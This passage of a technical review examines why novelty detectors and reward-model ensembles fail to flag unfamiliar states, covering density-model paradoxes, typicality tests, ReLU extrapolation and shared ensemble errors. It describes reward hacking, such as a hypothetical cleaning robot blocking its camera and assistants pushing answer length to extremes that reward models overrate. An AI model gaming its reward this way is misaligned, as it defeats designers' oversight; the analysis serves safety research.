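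Researchers have run tests where only the combination of values is unfamiliar, though on tabular data with no time order. *ADBench* (2022) models how features depend on one another, then generates anomalies without that dependence. The distance to nearby training points detected these anomalies best. The Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, came second. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) also got its best results on such anomalies from a very local version of the Local Outlier Factor. This agrees with the 111 example, where only narrow bumps worked well.

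Density models can detect broken combinations, but less reliably than they detect points far from all the data. *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.982 for far-off points and 0.756 for broken combinations on a breast-cancer dataset, compared with 1.000 and 0.992 on a dataset of letters. A designer can't assume that a detector with a good overall score will do well on broken combinations in her own data.

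The same problem occurs with images. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. Most standard detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. When the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary images, most of them also accepted more than 90% of the impossible objects. The researchers' own method matches the parts of an object to those in training images and checks whether their positions fit. It reached an AUROC of 0.942 but still accepted 46% of the impossible objects. It also processed only 1.5 images a second, which would be too slow for most robots, while a simple detector processed 89.

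### Faults made of ordinary states

Delayed observations are hard to detect for a different reason. The fault replaces each state with a complete one from up to ten steps earlier. The craft was in that state, so both the values and their combination are ordinary, and a detector that scores single states cannot distinguish it from a current one. The state does not match the action taken, but even next-state prediction, which uses both, reached only 0.697.

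Action-dependent dynamics produced the lowest score. The simulator enlarges the craft's movements only on steps when the main engine fires, but the benchmark labels every step after the fault's onset as faulty. If the engine fired on a quarter of those steps, a detector that was perfect on them and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.625, close to the 0.636 that Mittag and colleagues measured. The labels may therefore explain part of the low score. Next-state prediction also tended to detect the dynamics faults late, even where its AUROC was high.

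Detection also depends on the size of the fault. The AUROC of 0.927 for scaled dynamics comes from a severe version that makes every movement 2.2 times as large. When movements were only 15% larger, the same detector's AUROC fell to 0.608.

A detector can perform well without identifying the fault. Kernel density did best on the stuck engine control, although it scores only states, not the controls. Repeating one action carries the craft into unusual states, which produce the high scores, but by then the craft may already be in trouble.

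### Range checks inside a neural network

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, apply range checks to the hidden layers of an image classifier instead of its inputs. This can detect some new combinations of familiar values, because each neuron combines several inputs. In the example with correlated features, a neuron that computed x₁ − x₂ would normally stay within about 1 of zero and would jump to 4 at (2, −2). A neuron that added the three yes-or-no features would give 0 or 2 in training and 3 at 111. But the check would miss 001, which is just as new, because its sum of 1 lies inside the training range. Whether a network has a useful neuron like these depends on what it learned for its own task.

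To build the monitor, the researchers run the training images through the network and record the outputs of neurons in layers near the end. They group these outputs by class, split each class into clusters and draw the smallest box that fits around each cluster. The monitor accepts the network's answer only if the outputs fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted class. Without clustering, one big box around a diagonal cloud would include the point (2, −2), which three small boxes along the cloud can leave out.

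Henzinger and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, training each network on some of the classes and treating the others as novel. With five known digits and five unknown ones, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms, though larger boxes also let in more of the unknown digits. The traffic sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

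They also tried "octagons", which are boxes with added limits on the sums and differences of each pair of neurons. An octagon on the raw features would exclude (2, −2) without any clustering, though it would still accept 111. On the digits, plain boxes on four layers detected more novelties with fewer false alarms than octagons on one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The boxes covered three more layers, so pairwise limits may still be useful, but the result suggests that watching more layers is a faster way to get information about combinations. A follow-up, *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), considered more flexible shapes and also kept boxes, partly because the other shapes take more computation.

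### Counting the unseen pairs

A designer can also count new combinations directly. Software testers do this because most failures come from interactions among only a few components. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply the idea to training data, using a measure that Lanus, Kuhn and others had developed:

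set-difference coverage = (combinations in the new data but not in the old) / (combinations in the new data)

The result is 0 if the old data contain every combination in the new data and 1 if they contain none. Continuous features have to go into bins first.

Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map produced by another neural network. An image counted as new if at least one pair of its factor values never appeared together in the upright images.

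| Rotation | Images with a new pair (of 10,000) | Accuracy on images without a new pair | Accuracy on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

The classifier is clearly more likely to misclassify images with new pairs, but most of its errors occur on images without them. At 45 degrees, an alarm on every new pair would catch about 25% of the classifier's mistakes and flag about 7% of its correct answers. At 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images contained no new pair, although all the images were turned on their side.

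The paper's main correlation is also of limited use for novelty detection. As accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees of rotation to 20% at 75 degrees, the share of the upright images' pairs that no longer appeared in the rotated images rose steadily from 4% to 25%. An operator could calculate that share only from a large batch of new data, not from a single state. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were new varied between 5% and 10% with no clear trend, and was 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees. The correlation also depends on the choice of factors. The researchers found no correlation without the map region, because rotation barely affects the other three factors. Two of the factors depend on the true digit, which a running system would not have.

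Coverage is more promising for designing a reward than as an alarm. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding by Lanus and colleagues that datasets with greater coverage produce better models, and a reward designer could use the same counts to choose her test situations. She can say what she wants when the car is going fast and the road is icy, whereas a Mahalanobis distance of 160 gives her little to work with. Ten features in five bins give at most 1,125 such pairs, many of which she could quickly rule out as impossible or harmless, but few designers would work through the 15,000 possible triples.

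## Image density models that rate foreign pictures as more likely than their own

Counting unseen pairs is practical for ten features sorted into bins, but even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. For inputs this large, researchers have used deep generative models, which are density models built from neural networks. The plan dates from 1994, when Christopher Bishop proposed that a network should decline to answer when its input has low density. In 2018 several groups found that the plan could fail, because their models gave some foreign pictures a higher density than the pictures used for training.

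### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the predictions together. A variational autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code, rebuilds it and gives an approximate density. Glow, a normalizing flow, turns the picture x into an equally long list of numbers f(x) through reversible steps, and computes

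log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_z is a simple density, usually a standard Gaussian, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

The researchers then scored SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. All three models gave the house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs. Models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing thumbnails, likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than the clothing. The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower figure means a higher density.

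| Pictures scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test pictures from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign pictures | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (digits) |
| One flat shade | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between house numbers and test photographs was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per picture. The whole distribution of house-number scores was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. It did not depend on when training stopped, and averaging the densities of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged.

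When the datasets were swapped, a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density. A detector can therefore perform very well when trained on one of two datasets and worse than chance when trained on the other.

### Why plain pictures get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result with a second-order approximation. If the foreign and training pictures have the same average, then

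average log p (foreign) − average log p (training) ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_foreign − Σ_training)]

H contains the second derivatives of log p, and each Σ is a covariance matrix. Near a peak, log p curves downward and H is negative, so foreign pictures with less variance receive higher densities. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and about 18% less variance. As a check, the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, and the densities rose.

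The approximation is crude, and it was worked out in full only for a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere. A simple Gaussian that treats every pixel value as independent would give SVHN an advantage of about 270 nats per picture (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but Glow's measured gap is about 2,290 nats. Variance in single pixels probably explains only part of this gap, because neighbouring pixels in smooth pictures are also easy to predict from one another.

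Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by the density that several kinds of network gave them, including a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. Smooth, plain photographs had the highest density and busy ones the lowest. The ranking from a newer PixelCNN had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by how well each photograph compresses as a JPEG file.

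Lu and colleagues then trained a Glow on a single photograph, the one the full model had given the lowest density. Its ranking of the test photographs still correlated with the full model's at 0.84 to 0.89. A model trained on one busy picture can hardly be measuring how closely other pictures resemble a training set. One of the networks, DINOv2, did not follow the pattern, which they attribute to its training on much larger images.

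### The empty centre of a Gaussian

Part of the puzzle would remain even with a perfect model, because in many dimensions the points of highest density can be points that practically never occur. A sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density at x is a constant minus ½‖x‖², so it is highest at the centre. But the squared length of a sample is close to 1,000, so its log density is about 500 nats lower than the centre's. Samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre, nearly all of them between 29 and 34.

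This happens because the space available at radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹. Going from radius 10 to radius 20 lowers the density by a factor of e¹⁵⁰ but multiplies the space by 2⁹⁹⁹, or about e⁶⁹². Coin tosses have the same property. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who got that sequence would doubt that the coin lands heads only 60% of the time.

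The typical set consists of the outcomes whose negative log density is close to its average, which is the entropy. For samples from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the log density has a standard deviation of about 22 nats. The log density at the centre is 500 nats above average, or about 22 standard deviations, so the centre is outside the typical set.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that house numbers resemble the centre of the Gaussian. Glow gave them a high density, but it never produced one when the researchers sampled from it. Their typicality test raises an alarm for a batch of M pictures when

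| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − entropy | > ε

They estimate the entropy from the training pictures. To set ε, they draw many batches of ordinary held-out pictures and take the 99th percentile of the left-hand side. Unlike Bishop's rule, the test rejects batches whose density is too high as well as too low. The table shows the share of foreign batches it detected while falsely flagging 1% to 5% of ordinary ones.

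| Model and training pictures | Foreign pictures | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Autoencoder, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |

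The last three rows differ only in the model. The PixelCNN gave clothes and letters almost identical densities, so larger batches did not help. A Glow trained on celebrity faces also failed on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their average density was closer to the entropy estimate than that of the model's own test faces, so no setting of ε could reject the photographs and keep the faces.

Batches are also awkward for an agent, which must wait for ten frames before it can run the test. Consecutive frames look alike, but the test's threshold is set using independent pictures. Averaging ten nearly identical frames removes much less variation than averaging ten unrelated ones, so ordinary video would raise more false alarms than the threshold is meant to allow.

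Some later work applies the typicality test to single pictures. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large improvements from doing this on house numbers and flat images, and *LACToS* (2026) describes typicality as more effective than density, especially in high dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), however, argues that typicality has very similar faults to density.

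### Density depends on the coordinates

A better model would not settle the matter, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, relabelling the inputs reversibly should not change which ones are anomalies. Densities break this principle. If z = f(x) is a reversible relabelling of a single number x, then

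p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Let f be the cumulative distribution F, which gives the probability of a value at or below x. The slope of F at x is p_X(x), so the density of F(x), which is p_X(x) divided by that slope, equals 1 everywhere. For a standard normal variable, the density at 3 is about 90 times lower than at 0. F maps 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 0.99865, and both of these new points have density 1. F(x) carries the same information as x, because F has an inverse here.

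The typicality test fails too, because the negative log density is 0 everywhere and the entropy is also 0. A reader could reasonably find 0.99865 suspicious for being so close to the edge, but only by knowing what the edge means, which can't be learned from the density. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can even swap an ordinary point with an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

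Everyday engineering choices of coordinates can also change how unusual a state looks. Suppose a car's recorded speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres per second, so every speed has the same density, 0.1. If the engineer records the square of the speed instead, because braking distance depends on it, the density is 0.05 at 1 metre per second and 0.005 at 10. The top speed now looks ten times less likely than 1 metre per second, though the car's behaviour is the same.

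Not everyone accepts this explanation for the house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh discuss concurrent work that assumes ordinary and foreign pictures never overlap. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero in any coordinates, so the trained models would be at fault. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise on the pixels gives every picture a nonzero density. The single-photograph experiment is good evidence that trained networks misjudge density, but an engineer who fixed them would still have to choose the coordinates.

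### Ratios, ensembles and reconstructions

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats this effect as a limit on density scores. Researchers have several ways to address it, each of which assumes something about the anomalies or the model.

A likelihood ratio scores x by log p_background(x) − log p(x). A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels. The engineer has to choose the background, which means assuming how anomalies are distributed. Scoring by plain density also involves such an assumption, because it is equivalent to using a uniform background and so treats anomalies as evenly spread over the data's original coordinates. Other backgrounds include a model trained on perturbed copies of the training pictures and an ordinary file compressor. Lu and colleagues tried a JPEG-based correction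 of this kind on Glow, and the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity.

Knowing where anomalies lie can matter more for detecting them than modelling the ordinary data well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in which the ordinary data follow a standard normal distribution and all the anomalies lie to the right. A Gaussian centred far to the left then separates anomalies from ordinary points better than the true distribution does.

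Ensemble methods rely on separately trained density models disagreeing about foreign inputs. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and scored each picture by its average log density minus the variance across the models. For house numbers, the AUROC was 0.075 with one model, far worse than guessing, and 1.00 with all five. This puzzled Choi and colleagues, because in a toy example with Gaussians the same score is highest at the empty centre. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried to reproduce the result for their 2019 paper, the house numbers scored at least as high as the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the reported AUROC is a weak basis for a safety alarm.

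A reconstruction score is the error left after a model restores an input that was compressed or had noise added to it. The score is useful only if the model restores familiar inputs well and foreign ones badly. Whether it does depends on how much information the compression or noise removes. If too little is removed, the model can copy almost anything. Choi and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on clothing turned digits into barely recognizable shapes, yet the pixel errors were about as large as those for clothing. Changing a training setting fixed the problem, but they knew to change it only because they had tested on digits.

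In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) proposes distorting each input before a flow scores it, with more distortion the less the input resembles a stored bank of ordinary pictures. The flow then rates ordinary pictures as more likely than foreign ones. This order holds even when the flow receives meaningless noise in place of the picture, which suggests that it comes mostly from the comparison with the stored pictures.

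### A covered lens

For an agent, the most worrying of Glow's results is the high density it assigns to a flat grey picture. If ice covers a robot's camera, or the robot drives up to a blank wall, its observation may have a higher density than anything in training, in which case a detector that flags only low density would miss it.

The designed reward can fail on the same images as the density model. Suppose a cleaning robot loses reward for every patch of dirt visible to its camera. If the lens is covered, no dirt is visible, so the blank frame gets both the best possible reward and a very high density. Adding a penalty for low-density observations as a precaution would give the robot another reason to block its camera.

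A two-sided test such as typicality should catch a completely grey frame, but a partly grey one is harder to catch. If bits added up in proportion to area, Glow would need 3.47 bits per dimension to encode a frame that was 81% flat grey and 19% random static, almost the same as for the average test photograph. Such a frame would pass any test based only on the density of the whole frame.

Pictures can also be unfamiliar without being unusually plain or detailed. When Choi and colleagues turned the CIFAR-10 photographs upside down, their ensemble had an AUROC of 0.504, no better than guessing. A detector built on a classifier trained on labelled pictures reached 0.842. A robot would need something like the classifier-based detector to detect that its camera was mounted upside down.

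### Diffusion scores on control data

The empty centre is less of a problem for agents that read a few physical measurements. The lander's state has eight features, and in an eight-dimensional Gaussian the log density at the centre is only 4 nats, or two standard deviations, above the average for samples. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) is about why the effect is rare in such data. Density still depends on the choice of coordinates, as the speed example shows.

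In *SCOPED*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) adapted typicality to diffusion models and tested it on a simulated humanoid. They divide the squared slope of the log density at a point by its downward curvature. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance σ², this ratio is ‖x‖²/(dσ²), which is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the centre. They trained one model on data from a standing policy and another on data from a walking policy. Each model gave ratios near 1 on its own data and higher, more scattered ratios on the other model's data.

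This result shows that the score can be used to detect unfamiliar behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the reward for that behaviour is right. Although the two tasks had identical physics and differed only in reward, standing and walking are different movements, and the recorded data also included the reward received at each step.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use reconstruction error in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Their detector adds noise to an action, has a diffusion model restore it given the state, and measures how far the result is from the original. They took 5,000 state-action pairs from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot data, and made an anomalous copy of each by adding Gaussian noise to the action. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on ordinary data.

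| Size of the added noise | Anomalous actions detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.964 |
| 1.0 | 96.6% | 0.998 |
| 5.0 | 100% | 1.000 |

The detector also flagged 43 of the 5,000 ordinary pairs, a false alarm rate of 0.86% per pair. These are good figures, but the test is easier than it looks. In D4RL's walking and running tasks, every motor command must lie between −1 and 1. If ordinary commands were spread evenly over that range and nobody clipped the noisy ones, noise of 0.5 would push about 20% of commands outside it. With six motors, 74% of the noisy actions would contain at least one out-of-range command, and a simple range check would catch them with no false alarms. A harder test would use actions that are within the range but taken in the wrong states.

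Wang and colleagues present reconstruction error as an alternative to density. But on a mixture of Gaussians, its correlation with the true negative log density was 0.97, so it may well depend on the choice of coordinates, as density does. They also varied the threshold by task, and for some datasets set it at the 80th percentile, which flags a fifth of the ordinary pairs. That may be acceptable during training, where an alarm only adjusts a value estimate, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to be useful.

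Their method predicts the state an unfamiliar action will lead to. It calls the action beneficial if that state is familiar and is expected to bring at least as much reward as the state the best familiar action would lead to. During training, it gives beneficial actions a bonus and penalizes the other unfamiliar ones. On one dataset of a running robot, this scored 63.0, compared with 58.8 for penalizing all unfamiliar actions.

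The benchmark's reward is correct by definition, so the benchmark can only test whether the bonus helps an agent collect more of that reward. With a designed reward, the same rule could do harm. The first time the robot vacuum dumps its dust, the action is unfamiliar, but it leads to a familiar state, a dusty floor, where the robot can still collect plenty of reward. The method would class the action as beneficial and train the robot to repeat it.

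## Learned reward networks at extreme inputs: rising scores and agreeing ensembles

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict how people would score an outcome. When such a model supplies the designed reward, using its uncertainty to detect novel states, instead of a separate density model, often fails for extreme values of familiar features, because common networks estimate less uncertainty at those values or give them ever higher scores.

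A range check would catch an extreme speed if speed were one of the inputs. Many reward models instead take images or text and infer speed or length internally, so there is no column of values to check. The boxes that Henzinger and colleagues drew around the values of hidden neurons are one alternative. Certainty about extremes is often reasonable in a classifier. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that an unusually extreme member of a class can lie far from all the training data and still clearly belong to the class. For example, a dog larger than any in the training pictures is still a dog. But a reward can peak, so a robot that moves faster than any in training may be moving too fast to earn a high reward.

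### Straight lines beyond the data

The mathematics is clearest for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z).

Suppose a robot's speed v is truly worth 4v − v², so the best speed is 2 m/s, with a reward of 4. People have scored runs only up to 1.8 m/s. A small ReLU network could fit their scores with

r(v) = 3.4v − 1.2 max(0, v − 0.6) − 1.2 max(0, v − 1.2)

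In the training range, the network's output is never more than 0.09 from the true reward. Its slope is 3.4 up to 0.6 m/s, 2.2 from 0.6 to 1.2 m/s, and 1.0 at all higher speeds, because no further unit switches on. At 6 m/s the network outputs 8.16, while the true reward is −12.

Larger networks behave the same way. While no unit switches on or off, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. N units have at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so the network is linear on each of a finite number of regions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to show that when an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the output eventually changes at a constant rate. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it, and because there are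 finitely many, the path must eventually stay in one of them.

### Confidence that tends to certainty

A classifier has one such output f_k for each class and converts the outputs into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

A classifier's confidence is the largest of its class probabilities. Far out, each class's output changes linearly with distance, so the lead of the class whose output rises fastest keeps growing. If two outputs rise from zero with slopes of 1.0 and 0.8, the confidence is 88% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 50.

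Hein and colleagues prove that the classifier's confidence tends to 1 as the input moves outwards in almost any direction, provided no two classes have identical weights on the inputs within any region. If two did, the gap between their outputs would stay constant as the input moved outwards within that region. The researchers can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network. Dividing all the outputs by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, but the confidence still tends to 1, only further out.

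They tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

Their remedy is to fill half of each training batch with noise images and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. Before each training step, the program searches close to each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident, and trains on that version. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut the average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26% and raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.981, without increasing the error on ordinary photographs. The AUROC did not improve for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs of other objects, where it went from 0.856 to 0.852.

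The retrained networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them too. The median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digits, which is too large to reach in practice. But for a network trained on CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9. Retraining moves the overconfidence farther out by an unpredictable amount.

Some other models become less confident as inputs get farther from the training data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several models on unfamiliar inputs. The ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities, while a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to training points, gave probabilities near 50%.

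### Two networks that agree on going faster

A reward network has a single output that is not converted to probabilities, so at extreme inputs the reward itself follows a straight line. In directions where that line slopes upwards, the reward increases without limit. An agent that searches for high scores will tend to find those directions.

The usual safeguard is an ensemble. Suppose a second network fits the same scores but changes slope at 0.55 and 1.1 m/s, which gives it a final slope of 1.1. Both networks correctly give 3.96 at 1.8 m/s, but their outputs diverge above that speed.

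| Speed (m/s) | True reward | Mean of the two | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 3.96 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 5.22 | 0.06 | 5.10 |
| 3.8 | 0.76 | 6.06 | 0.10 | 5.86 |
| 6.0 | −12.00 | 8.37 | 0.21 | 7.95 |

Disagreement grows with speed, so any fixed threshold eventually raises an alarm. Within the training range, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.03. A threshold just above that raises an alarm at about 2.4 m/s, when little has gone wrong. A threshold of 0.1, which an engineer might reasonably choose to limit false alarms, doesn't raise an alarm until 3.8 m/s, when most of the reward is lost.

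Using the disagreement as a penalty works much worse. For each extra metre per second, the mean prediction rises by 1.05 and the standard deviation by 0.05, so the mean minus two standard deviations still rises by 0.95. An agent that maximizes this penalized score therefore keeps accelerating. The penalty would have to exceed 21 standard deviations for the score to decrease with speed. Taking the lower of the two predictions doesn't help, because it still rises by 1.0 for each extra metre per second.

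### Why the members share errors

Engineers can build an ensemble by giving each network different random starting weights, a different data order, or a different random sample of the data, called a bootstrap sample. A design that needs less compute shares most of the network and trains only several small output layers, or heads. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads on one language model gave much of the benefit of three full reward models.

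In all these designs, the ensemble members learn from the same people's scores and usually have the same architecture. Neither network in the speed example has data from above 1.8 m/s, and both extend the last slope they learned. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment where the target depended only on distance from a centre. At distances outside the training range, the ReLU networks made large errors but barely disagreed with each other, which the paper calls "consensus without competence". Networks with the circular symmetry built in were accurate at new angles but made even larger errors at new distances.

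Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. Suppose J models make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between each pair. Then

variance of the average error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

As the correlation rises, the average becomes less reliable and the disagreement shrinks. At 4 m/s the two speed networks overrate the true reward by 6.16 and 6.38. Their shared error is 6.27, and the disagreement reflects only the remaining 0.11. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to identify the shared error from the scores alone, because a change in the true quality would produce the same scores.

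In one test, four language-model judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. If the judges have equal variances, that implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them. At that correlation, a thousand judges would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

### Ensembles in control tasks

Early tests in reinforcement learning looked encouraging. In 2020, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues used ten heads that predicted the total future reward of each action (*Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They trained a lander with the landing pad in the upper left of the screen, then moved the pad towards the lower right. The detector raised an alarm when the variance of the heads' predictions exceeded the training average by one standard deviation.

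The best version had an F1 score of 0.903 when the pad was moved farthest (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are genuine and the share of novel states that raise one). Versions based on dropout, which switches off random units and treats the resulting spread as uncertainty, gave erratic results. The threshold is loose, since about 16% of ordinary steps would exceed it if the scores were normally distributed. A simple range check would have perfectly separated training states from those in the hardest test, because the state included the pad's horizontal coordinate, which lay between 2 and 5 in training and between 7 and 10 in that test.

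Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of two balancing tasks and corrupted the images of a video game. When they made the pole four times as long in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, their ensemble's AUROC averaged 0.883 over five trials, with a best of 0.993. These results were a poor guide to its performance on Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright. The ensemble's best AUROC there was 0.619, against 0.727 for dropout.

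*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested whether five networks disagreed more when their predictions of the future were worse. The correlation was 0.678 in situations like those a trained policy meets, but only 0.027 in situations produced by random behaviour, so disagreement was almost useless as an alarm where one would matter most. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025), a chemistry paper, describes ensembles whose predictions converge at extreme inputs. Disagreement kept growing in the speed example, but an engineer cannot count on that.

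Better-chosen random functions can make ensemble members disagree more. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) adds a fixed random function to each member before training, so that the members differ wherever the data don't make them agree. Random ReLU networks are nearly straight lines over the range tested and add little variety, so the AUROC for detecting new inputs on eight tabular datasets was 0.749, against 0.734 for an ordinary bootstrapped ensemble. Wavier random functions raised it to 0.844. Although its AUROC was lower, the bootstrapped ensemble's disagreement had the highest average correlation with its actual errors on those datasets.

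A threshold copied from another project also means very little, because a training setting can control how much an ensemble disagrees, as Young found. Doubling that setting quadruples the variance.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models for language assistants face a harder test than those for the control tasks, because the assistant is trained to find answers that score well. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained five small reward models on its preferences, varying only the random seed, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate human disagreement. They then took up to 12,500 answers to each question and picked the one the small models scored highest.

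Selecting answers more aggressively with a single small model can keep raising that model's score while the large model's score falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Coste and colleagues did not see this fall when they selected answers by the lowest of an ensemble's five scores, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The chosen answers scored about 30% better than those chosen by single models, and about 75% better when the preference data contained errors. When they trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from its original behaviour to prevent overoptimization.

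These gains are real, and they come from errors that some members don't share. Where every member rises together, the same rules fail. The multiplier that worked best for selection was 0.5. In the speed example, the mean minus 0.5 times the variance does eventually turn down, because variance grows with the square of the distance, but only at about 422 m/s. (The right multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between the two cases.)

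Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked directly for shared errors. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when scoring the same 16 answers, two reward models built on different language models gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Ensembles whose members were built on different language models resisted overoptimization better than ensembles whose members shared one.

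Some errors persisted in every ensemble. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused a formulaic answer format. Summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy. Length is a familiar feature of text, but training pushed it to an extreme that every reward model scored highly, much as both networks in the speed example gave 6 m/s a high score. The ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly, because text can't be multiplied by a constant like a numeric input, but the practical result is similar.

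Reward models can also appear to disagree when they don't. People usually train them on pairs of answers, which fixes only the difference between the two scores. One model might score two answers 1 and 2 while another scores them 6 and 7. Both score the second answer 1 point higher than the first, but the models' scores for each answer are 5 points apart, and the lowest score always comes from the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues correct this by pulling the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

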